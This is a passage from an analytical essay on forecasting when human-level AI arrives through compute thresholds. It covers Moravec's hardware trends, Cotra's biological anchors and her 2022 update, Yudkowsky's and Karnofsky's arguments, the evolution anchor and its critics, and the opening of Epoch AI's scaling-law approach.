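| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 2028 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of the mechanistic range) | 2045 |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% likely to fall short) | 2078 |

A faster trend would bring the dates closer together. In 1974 Moravec calculated that the price of transistors had been falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a change of four orders of magnitude takes 20 years.

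The dates also depend on the assumed budget, which can move them by decades even if the estimate of the brain's computation stays fixed. For a buyer with $1 billion, Fugaku had already passed the top of the mechanistic range in 2020, 25 years before a buyer with $10,000 gets there. Moravec's assumed budget fell from a few billion dollars in the 1970s to $1,000 in the 1990s, a drop of more than six orders of magnitude. With a 2.5-year doubling time, that drop delays the date by more than 50 years, longer than the trend takes to cross the whole mechanistic range.

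### Why matching the brain's speed is not enough

These dates apply to AGI only if human-level software arrives at about the same time as the hardware. Moravec argued that it would, because growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He pointed out that AI had tended to improve as researchers got faster computers. For decades, AI researchers' computers ran at about a million operations per second. When they reached 100 million in the 1990s, robots began to do things such as drive long distances at speed.

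The economist Robin Hanson questioned the argument in an exchange of comments (Hanson and Moravec 1998), asking whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. In reply to an earlier question, Moravec said that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take a great deal of accumulated knowledge as well as fast hardware. He proposed to build it up in stages, as evolution had. The plan is plausible, but it depends on acquiring that knowledge, and a trend in hardware prices does not include the cost of doing so.

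The record since then supports Hanson's doubts. In 2004 Virginia Tech built a computer out of 1,100 Macintoshes, for about $6 million, that exceeded the 10¹³ operations per second of Moravec's 1988 threshold. Human-level AI did not follow, even after Fugaku passed 10¹⁷. Moravec could fairly answer that AI researchers did not have access to such machines. But computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle to simulating even a much smaller brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet in 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

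Machine learning lets us estimate part of the missing compute. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Cotra objects to the forecasts of the 1990s because of this gap, since 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is only an estimate of the compute needed to run a brain-like program.

The brain's speed is still a useful anchor, because a model that takes more compute to run will usually take more compute to train. Cotra therefore used Carlsmith's work to estimate how large a human-level model might be, as a first step towards estimating the compute needed to train one.

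## The compute needed to train a brain-sized model

Cotra's 2020 report estimates how large a transformative model would have to be and how much experience it would need in training, then multiplies the two. Because the amount of experience is so uncertain, Cotra does the calculation several ways and adds some estimates that do not depend on the model's size. The threshold is a weighted mixture of these six estimates, called anchors, with some weight held back in case all six are too low. Every figure assumes the algorithms of 2020.

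### From the brain's speed to the size of a model

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's main range. To compare a model with a brain, Cotra counts the model's operations per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. As Epoch AI explains, people read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words.

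Cotra supposes that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times the figure for the brain. The factor of ten is a judgment about how engineers' designs compare with nature's. One piece of evidence is a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, who found that machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Cotra also checked the estimate by comparing AI systems with animals. It implied that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which Cotra thought was not obviously wrong. This check is weak because no existing test can measure both bees and language models.

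A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can measure how many operations each parameter accounts for every time a network runs, and in most existing networks it is 1 to 100. They can only guess how often a transformative model would run. Cotra suggests 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second, because a synapse passes on a spike about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and they react in about a quarter of a second. Together, these ranges allow 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. For simplicity, Cotra divides the model's speed by about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

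### From size to training compute

The formula for training compute has three factors:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points**

Larger models need more data points to train. Cotra's central estimate is 1,700 × P^0.8 data points, where P is the number of parameters. Cotra chose the exponent partly by judgment, weighing theory, which suggests an exponent of 1, against experiments, which had given values from about 0.4 to 1.4. Those experiments used models far smaller than a brain-sized one.

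The model's speed affects training compute twice, because a faster model also has more parameters and so needs more data. Making the model ten times as fast multiplies training compute by roughly 60 (10 to the power 1.8). Carlsmith's four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain therefore become about seven in the threshold.

The remaining factor, subjective seconds per data point, is the horizon length, which is the amount of experience a model must process before it's possible to tell whether a change to it has improved its performance. Feedback on predicting the next word comes almost at once, while feedback on running a company might take years. Cotra considered every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called this the report's largest source of uncertainty.

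### Why the horizon might be long or short

In the case for a long horizon, a transformative model would need to replace workers in a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of research to speed up economic growth tenfold. Both involve learning unfamiliar things quickly, and the standard training procedure is very slow at this. Professional players of the video game Dota train for a few years, whereas OpenAI gave its Dota program 7,000 years' worth of play. Cotra doubted that researchers would soon write a learning procedure as efficient as a person's. They might instead use the slow procedure to find a model that learns quickly by itself, an approach called meta-learning.

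Evolution seems to have produced human learning in a similar way, by favouring animals that learned well over their lives. A generation lasted months or years, so Cotra takes that as the natural first guess for how long it takes to tell which of two models learns better. The guess rests on analogy, and nobody had measured the horizon length of meta-learning on that scale.

Cotra gives several reasons why the horizon could be much shorter:

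- A model can imitate experts, or people can rate each step as it happens, much as adults approve of a child's brushing its teeth long before the benefit appears.
- Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together to reach a complex decision.
- Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones.
- Long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from few examples. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played well after training with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

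Real training would mix long and short tasks, and the average task length depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest last seconds, the average is almost four days. In another of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. With a share of 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes, and with a share of 20% it is 4.4 years. That difference changes the threshold by about five orders of magnitude, and no experiment at the time could have shown which share was more realistic.

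Cotra's report splits the range of horizon lengths into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale, a division it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 second to 17 minutes, the medium-horizon anchor 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long-horizon anchor 12 days to about 32 years.

### The medium-horizon anchor worked through

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. Using only central figures, the calculation runs as follows:

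| Step | Central figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Judgment, based on Carlsmith's range |
| Speed of the model | 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second | Judgment that engineers' designs need ten times as much |
| Parameters | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Measured ratios for existing networks, plus a guess at how often the model runs |
| Data points | 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | Experiments on much smaller models, plus a judgment about the exponent |
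| Horizon length | 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ subjective seconds | Judgment |
| Training compute | 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | Multiplication |

The model would go through about 650 billion subjective years of experience. Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of the product in the table. The two need not match, because Cotra's report combines probability distributions instead of multiplying central figures. At Cotra's optimistic price for 2020, 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, even the median amount of compute would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output.

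Only two of the inputs rest on measurements of AI systems, and both extend those measurements well beyond the systems that researchers had tested.

### A human lifetime and the human genome

The lifetime anchor needs no estimate of the model's size. Cotra assumes that people reach peak productivity at about age 32, after a billion seconds. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it has performed 10²⁴ FLOP by then. That is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

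Cotra then multiplies the figure by 1,000 for two reasons. Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a model would have to learn. Models also need more experience than people, and GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Neither reason determines how large the factor should be, and Cotra says that 1,000 was chosen "somewhat arbitrarily".

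Even the resulting estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP left a substantial chance that less compute than AlphaStar used would have been enough. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and Cotra reasoned that if a similar sum could buy transformative AI, some company would already have spent it. She therefore rules out thresholds below 10²³ FLOP and assigns less probability to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, raising its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The reasoning is sensible, but the cut-offs are judgments, and the argument assumes that companies would have recognised such a good investment when they could have made it.

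For the genome anchor, Cotra uses the same formula and keeps the model's speed at 10¹⁶, but reduces the parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and engineers might do something similar. The horizon is one to 32 years, because the model still has to acquire abilities that evolution selected over generations. The median estimate is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

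Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model, since each parameter would have to account for millions of times as much computation as in an ordinary network. Cotra found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of an ordinary model's training has to be long-horizon, but there was evidence against that too. By Cotra's estimate, training an ordinary network to learn new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. Under the genome anchor, it would have cost only a few million dollars, yet researchers had tried meta-learning and had not reached that level.

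### How the anchors combine into one threshold

Cotra's sixth anchor is the computation of evolution, and the remaining weight is for the case in which even that much is not enough.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of a growing brain | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Seconds or minutes of experience per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
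| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome, and a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Hours or days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Months or years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as in evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All six anchors are too low | None given | 10% |

All the weights are Cotra's personal probabilities. Cotra treats the long-horizon anchor as the default and gives an 80% chance that it, or something needing less compute, would work, but adds that someone else could reasonably say a third. Changing only that probability to a third would raise the median threshold by several orders of magnitude, into the evolution anchor's range. Cotra could also see someone giving a 25% chance, though not 50%, that all the anchors are too low. The report gives this a 10% chance, and Cotra assumes that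 in that case transformative AI does not arrive this century.

Anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor get 35% of the weight, and another 35% goes to anchors that require more or to none of the anchors. The median of the mixture is therefore close to the medium-horizon median. Using only the medium-horizon anchor would make the forecast much narrower but would hardly change its median date.

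Cotra used three growth rates to turn the threshold into dates, according to Epoch AI's summary. She assumed that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest country's output. She also assumed that the efficiency of algorithms doubles every two to three years. This last rate was also partly a judgment. A study of image classifiers had found a doubling about every 16 months, but Cotra expected slower progress on problems that researchers were not optimising so directly.

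While all three trends continue, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold change in the threshold moves the date by about two and a half years. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, which puts their dates at least 18 years apart, and further apart once spending reaches its ceiling. The full calculation gives an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

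### The 2022 update

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022).

Part of the change came from a lower threshold. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought it would be enough to automate most AI research and engineering, because AI that could do this would speed up its own field many times over and soon lead to systems that could do the rest. Cotra had also come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, which lowers the threshold further. This second change follows partly from the first, since code gives quick feedback and a model for AI research needs fewer different skills.

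The other part came from the trend. AI had progressed surprisingly fast in the two years since the report, and models had kept improving as they got larger.

By the report's own numbers, lowering the median threshold all the way from the medium-horizon figure to the short-horizon one, a fall of 3.5 orders of magnitude, would have brought the date forward by about nine years. For the trend alone to bring it forward by ten years, effective compute would have had to grow 1.5 times as fast, covering in 20 years the growth that the report spread over 30. Both changes happened at once, so neither had to be that large, although Cotra also found reasons for later dates, including possible regulation and the difficulty of turning AI's abilities into economic effects. Cotra attributed the earlier dates mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to events. If so, the change in the threshold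 contributed more than the change in the trend.

Faster progress brings forward the date of any event on the trend, while a lower threshold replaces the event being forecast with an easier one. The full ten-year shift therefore doesn't apply to a forecast of tenfold economic growth.

One piece of evidence suggested a higher threshold. A comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that Cotra had left out a finding from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022. DeepMind found that developers should increase data in proportion to parameters, using about 20 words or word fragments per parameter. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would then need 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times Cotra's central figure, which would raise the threshold by the same factor. This adjustment is uncertain because Chinchilla also outperformed much larger models, so a transformative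 model might need fewer parameters.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay's subtitle calls it "The Trick That Never Works". It is an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988, with a Moravec who projects strong AI for about 2010, and goes on to Cotra's report. The argument has roughly these steps:

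1. The amount of a resource that a machine needs depends on how the machine works. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.
2. AGI will not work as the brain does, and developers will not find it as evolution found the brain. It will use computation differently.
3. To get from the brain's computation to an AI's, a forecaster therefore needs a conversion factor, and nobody can know that factor before knowing how to build the AI.
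4. The factor will also change before AGI arrives. Researchers will find new methods that need far less compute, and nobody can predict when.
5. An estimate based on the brain therefore carries almost no information about when AGI will arrive.

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late, but that is a separate opinion. The argument above is that the dates have no basis, and it would apply equally to a brain-based forecast of 2030.

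The first two steps are hard to dispute, and Cotra does not rely on denying them, since the report includes one factor for the difference between brains and models and another for better algorithms. Cotra and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the third step. Cotra thinks that looking at bees, mice and existing networks can give a poor estimate of the conversion factor, to within several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thinks that such comparisons do not constrain it at all. The factor of 1,000 in the lifetime anchor supports Yudkowsky's view, since the reasons for it would fit 100 or 100,000 about as well. The number of data points per parameter is better evidence for Cotra's view, because it comes from experiments on the kind of system that developers went on to build.

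Biological comparisons still provide some information about when AGI might arrive. A network with far less capacity than an insect's brain probably can't do a scientist's job, and a training run that uses as much computation as evolution did would probably find something useful. Those limits are very far apart, but they exclude some dates.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when Cotra worked there, gives more weight to such limits. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but still finds it very useful. He also used the distinction between bounding and pinpointing to answer Yudkowsky directly.

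On this reading, Cotra asks when developers could afford to build transformative AI with methods like those of 2020 and an enormous amount of compute. They may well find a cheaper way first, in which case AI will arrive sooner. The forecast does not require AI to work like a brain, and Yudkowsky's fourth step becomes a reason to expect an earlier date rather than to ignore the estimate. Epoch AI calls the date a "soft upper bound" for the same reason.

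Yudkowsky anticipates this defence in his dialogue. If new methods will predictably reduce the compute needed for AGI, the forecaster should have centred the distribution on a date earlier than 2050. And if the old methods would never have worked with any amount of compute, 2050 is not an upper bound either.

The second point is the more serious one for Karnofsky, but Cotra's report does estimate a 10% chance that all six anchors are too low. The first is a fair criticism of how people used the report. The median of 2050 is not a bound, because it gives 35% of the weight to the anchors that require less compute. The upper part of the distribution is a better place to look for a bound, and there the report gives a 78% chance of AGI by 2100. That is a much less striking result than "AGI around 2050", but it depends less on the conversion factor being right.

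### The 2026 exchange

By 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, judged that the report's median date in the 2050s was no longer plausible and that most of the discussion now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He still defended much of the report, arguing that Cotra had been right about the benefits of making models larger, had foreseen the AI boom, and had been right about most of the assumptions that contemporaries challenged. He attributed the late date mainly to the report's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve, which turned out to be too low. According to a follow-up post of readers' comments on the blog, the study of algorithmic progress that Cotra used was the only one that existed at the time.

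If Alexander is right, the error was mostly in the trend, and Yudkowsky's third step, which concerns the threshold, remains untested. But the fourth step looks better supported, because Yudkowsky had said that forecasters could not predict how quickly new methods would cut the compute required, and Cotra got that rate wrong.

Critics who side with Yudkowsky go further, arguing that multiplying rough guesses does not give a useful answer if one of them could be off by many orders of magnitude, as the horizon length could. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about five, which is still useful. The critics also argue that averaging several anchors helps only if the method that produced them was sound. Alexander defends the forecast on the grounds that the extreme anchors cancel out and removing them barely changes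 the result. The weights support this for the median, but the cancellation does not show that the remaining anchor is any good, which is what the critics dispute.

The remaining anchor is still hard to test, because the result depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If they have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, well below the short-horizon median of 10³¹. If they have become ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress, the same run is equivalent to 10³² FLOP and has passed that median without transforming the economy. Both figures are below the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, by more than five orders of magnitude at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster rate.

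## The computation of evolution as a threshold

Cotra's evolution anchor rests on the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Epoch AI describes the anchor as treating evolution as a very large search that eventually found the human brain. If a blind search succeeded with a certain amount of computation, developers with the same amount should be able to succeed too, even if they never found a cleverer method. Cotra gives this anchor only a tenth of the total weight, but it has more influence than that suggests because people often use it as an upper bound on the threshold.

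The reasoning is older than Cotra's report. In 1976 Moravec compared AI with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before engineers managed it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from evolution's success. The weaker is that intelligence cannot be extremely hard to design if a blind process produced it. The stronger is that a fast enough computer could repeat evolution's search. A threshold in FLOP depends on the stronger conclusion, because the weaker one gives no figure for the computation needed.

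### Counting the animals

Cotra multiplies three rough estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first nervous systems | 10¹⁶ seconds | Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago |
| Animals alive at any time | 10²¹ | Estimates of the number of nematodes, from 10²⁰ to 10²² |
| Computation per animal | 10⁴ FLOP/s | The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses |
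| **Total** | **10⁴¹ FLOP** | Multiplication |

Nematodes, which are tiny worms, together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's roughly seven billion people come close, at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, but humans did not exist for almost all of the period, while very small animals were probably about as numerous as they are now. Cotra therefore treats a nematode as the average ancestor. The arithmetic is approximate, since 600 million years is nearer 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor-of-two error hardly matters here.

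Shulman and Bostrom had earlier counted neurons instead. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), then multiplied by ten to include other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and 1.2 million with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, and they also considered cruder and finer models. They concluded that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Over that year, it would perform 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, although the inputs they list imply a low end about 1,000 times higher.

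Nearly all of this range comes from how much detail a model neuron needs, which is also the main uncertainty in estimates of the brain's speed. Cotra's figure for a nematode, which has about 300 neurons, is roughly 33 FLOP/s per neuron. That is less than even the very simple model requires, so someone who thinks neurons are complicated should expect a total well above 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### How much engineers could save

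Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and greater intelligence often does not. A better brain may use more energy and take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of the selection in evolution was for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the competition between immune systems and parasites, and that the same lethal mutations keep occurring. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, using steadily harder tests, and could use smaller populations. Cotra notes that animals were as numerous as their habitats could support, which was probably far more than an efficient search would need.

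Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If the trend is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the difference between 5 and 25 shifts the forecast by 40 years.

The results of past AI systems suggest that AI development needs far less computation than evolution used. By Cotra's count, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution, so a method no better than evolution should have produced something like the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution. A comment on the LessWrong post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* argues that the anchor accounts so poorly for the success of deep learning that it deserves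 no further consideration.

That is a good reason not to use 10⁴¹ FLOP as a best guess, but it does not rule it out as an upper bound, because more efficient methods only lower the threshold. The comparison also slightly favors GPT-4, which learned from text that people had already written.

Cotra agreed that engineers could improve on evolution but still left the anchor's median at 10⁴¹. This was partly a rough allowance for computation that the count might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons.

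### The cost of bodies and environments

Neurons respond to an animal's surroundings, so a rerun of evolution would have to compute the surroundings as well. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts only the neurons, and that the error could be many orders of magnitude. DeepMind's Go program, for example, needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. The size of the error depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be:

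| Simulated world | Cost over the whole of evolution (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One copy of the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| The atmosphere, as in a climate model | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| The Earth's surface, with a graphics card for every 10-metre square | About 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| A graphics card for every nematode | About 10⁴⁸ |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the two lowest figures, which would make no visible difference to Cotra's total. But these figures are for a single game and a single atmosphere, neither of which contains anything like 10²¹ animals that eat and compete with one another. The highest figure comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose. It allows one FLOP per second for each atom, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is probably much too low. It also multiplies the number of atoms in ten billion people by a million to cover everything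 else, a step they call arbitrary.

The figures for graphics cards come from a reply to Sempere. The commenter pointed out that 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the environment would be less than half of what Cotra already allows for neurons, and would be enough for a detailed physical simulation of the Earth's whole surface. Sempere was not sure that a world could be divided into squares like this, because things move from one square to another. Another commenter thought that AI might evolve by playing fairly simple games for an extremely long time. A third argued that simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons, such as through their immune systems, so the count leaves out computation inside bodies as well as outside them.

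Elsewhere in the report, Cotra considered how much computation the environments would need and thought it would probably be less than the model would need. Programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and abstract mathematical problems take almost no computation to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely.

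These replies make a requirement like 10⁶⁰ FLOP look very unlikely, but they change the argument. Evolution is evidence only that brains can become intelligent in the world as it was, not in a much simpler one. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into this problem when they tried to work out the simplest sufficient environment. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because the answer would have depended on speculation about what evolution could have done in a simpler world.

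The objection has little effect on Cotra's overall forecast. As one commenter noted, the evolution anchor has so little weight that raising it by six orders of magnitude barely changes the result. The objection matters much more to someone who relies on 10⁴¹ FLOP as a limit.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would be true whether most planets with life produce human-level intelligence or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. If Earth was extremely lucky, a single rerun of its history would almost certainly not produce such intelligence, and the threshold would have to include the computation for a vast number of reruns.

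People disagree about what they should conclude from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, they should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. About 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such observers would exist if intelligence were easy to evolve, so the assumption almost rules out its being hard to evolve, whatever biologists discover. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to settling a factual question with so little evidence.

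Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from a group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Everyone in that group finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this fact alone cannot show whether intelligence evolved easily. Other facts can show this if observers were not guaranteed to find them.

Intelligence also evolved in animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory, complex learning and tool use. So did crows and elephants. This is good evidence that evolving clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems does not take extraordinary luck. The evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say happened only once, or the step from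 clever animals to people.

The timing of human evolution provides further evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligence may require several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete them all, the habitable time left tends to be about as long as the gap between steps. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when people appeared, so there cannot have been very many hard steps. Robin Hanson calculated that, with seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) describes newer research suggesting that the steps may be less improbable than Carter thought.

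Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer selection weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it. Ege Erdil has tried to estimate how much observer selection affects the threshold, using a model by Hanson in which one expansionist civilisation arises for every 10²⁰ planets. Multiplying Cotra's figure by 10²⁰ would be too pessimistic, because one long search achieves much more than many short ones with the same total computation. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil's adjustment is at most six orders of magnitude. The adjustment could be zero if all the relevant abilities appeared within the last ten million years, since hard steps in the model are about 300 million years apart.

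### Ahuja and Schmidt's revision

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt reviewed these criticisms in 2023 during a mentorship programme, then revised the figure using Erdil's energy-based method. Erdil took the physical minimum energy needed to erase information, which Carlsmith had used for the brain, and applied it to the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ joules that the Earth receives each year. He then lowered the result to 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years, mainly because living things are much less efficient than the physical limit and most of the energy never contributes to evolution.

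Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a person. They divided the brain's computation either by the energy the brain uses or by all the energy in a person's food. They expected this efficiency to still be too high, because an average joule of sunlight surely supports less computation than an average joule in a human body.

| Conversion from energy to FLOP | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
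|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | 6 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Energy used by the brain | 2 × 10³⁶ | 9 × 10³⁷ | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy in food | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10³⁷ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

They suggest replacing Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP with an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰, which would bring the date forward by less than a year and a half on a trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. But 10⁴¹ is the median of Cotra's anchor, so their best guesses are a fairer comparison. Those are three to four orders of magnitude lower, which would bring the date forward by six to eight years and put the evolution anchor slightly below Cotra's long-horizon one.

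The revised upper bounds are uncertain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, a billion years of the Earth's energy would power about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP at the same efficiency. The published figures are millions of times lower, so they must depend heavily on further discounts, such as for energy that animals never used. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft and express strong doubts about measuring evolution in FLOP. They also warn that their figures probably leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment.

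### When the figure would be an upper bound

Evolution appeals to people who want an upper bound because even a sceptic who rejects every guess about how neural networks learn can accept that a search on this scale once produced human intelligence. The choice of upper bound also affects the probability of early dates. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next 20 orders of magnitude, each has a 5% chance of containing it. Extending the range to 40 orders of magnitude lowers that chance to 2.5%, including for the few that developers will cross soon.

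Cotra's report does not treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as a strict limit. Since it is the anchor's median, the threshold is as likely to be above it as below it even if the anchor is the right one. For the figure to be a true upper bound, several things would have to hold:

- Simulating bodies and surroundings adds little to the cost, or a much simpler world works as well as the real one.
- Evolution would probably succeed again if someone reran it.
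- Developers can build a search at least as good as natural selection. The designs that evolution tried may include kinds of brain that the neural networks of 2020 could not represent, as Jennifer Lin argues in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise.
- Human-level intelligence is enough for transformative AI.

Greater efficiency could make up for a failure of either of the first two conditions. For example, if engineers can reduce the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude, the bound holds even if simulating the environment takes a billion times as much computation as simulating the neurons. The success of deep learning makes a reduction of that size plausible, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is a reasonable loose upper bound. But this defence depends on how well engineers' methods work, which is what the sceptic doubted.

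Even a sound bound on compute would not guarantee AGI by any particular date. Epoch AI notes that Cotra expected the price of computation to fall by about six orders of magnitude and then level off. Starting from Cotra's price for 2020, a trillion dollars would then buy 10³⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms would have to make up the remaining six orders of magnitude, and progress in training neural networks may do little to reduce the compute needed to simulate worms and their surroundings.

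## Thresholds from scaling laws and from partial automation

Brain-based thresholds depend on a conversion from biology to machines that nobody can measure. Epoch AI's Direct Approach avoids the conversion by starting from measurements of language models. Models of partial automation replace the single threshold with a range of compute over which AI automates more and more tasks.

### How a scaling law gives a threshold

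Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, and the Direct Approach uses the curve that DeepMind fitted in its work on Chinchilla:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

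Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Some loss, E, would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the excess loss above E to calculate how much text a judge must read to tell the model from a human expert. The judge is assumed to be ideal, starting undecided and knowing how likely each source is to produce any given token. On average, each token moves the logarithm of the judge's odds towards the right answer by the excess loss. As *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains, halving the excess loss therefore doubles the time the judge needs.

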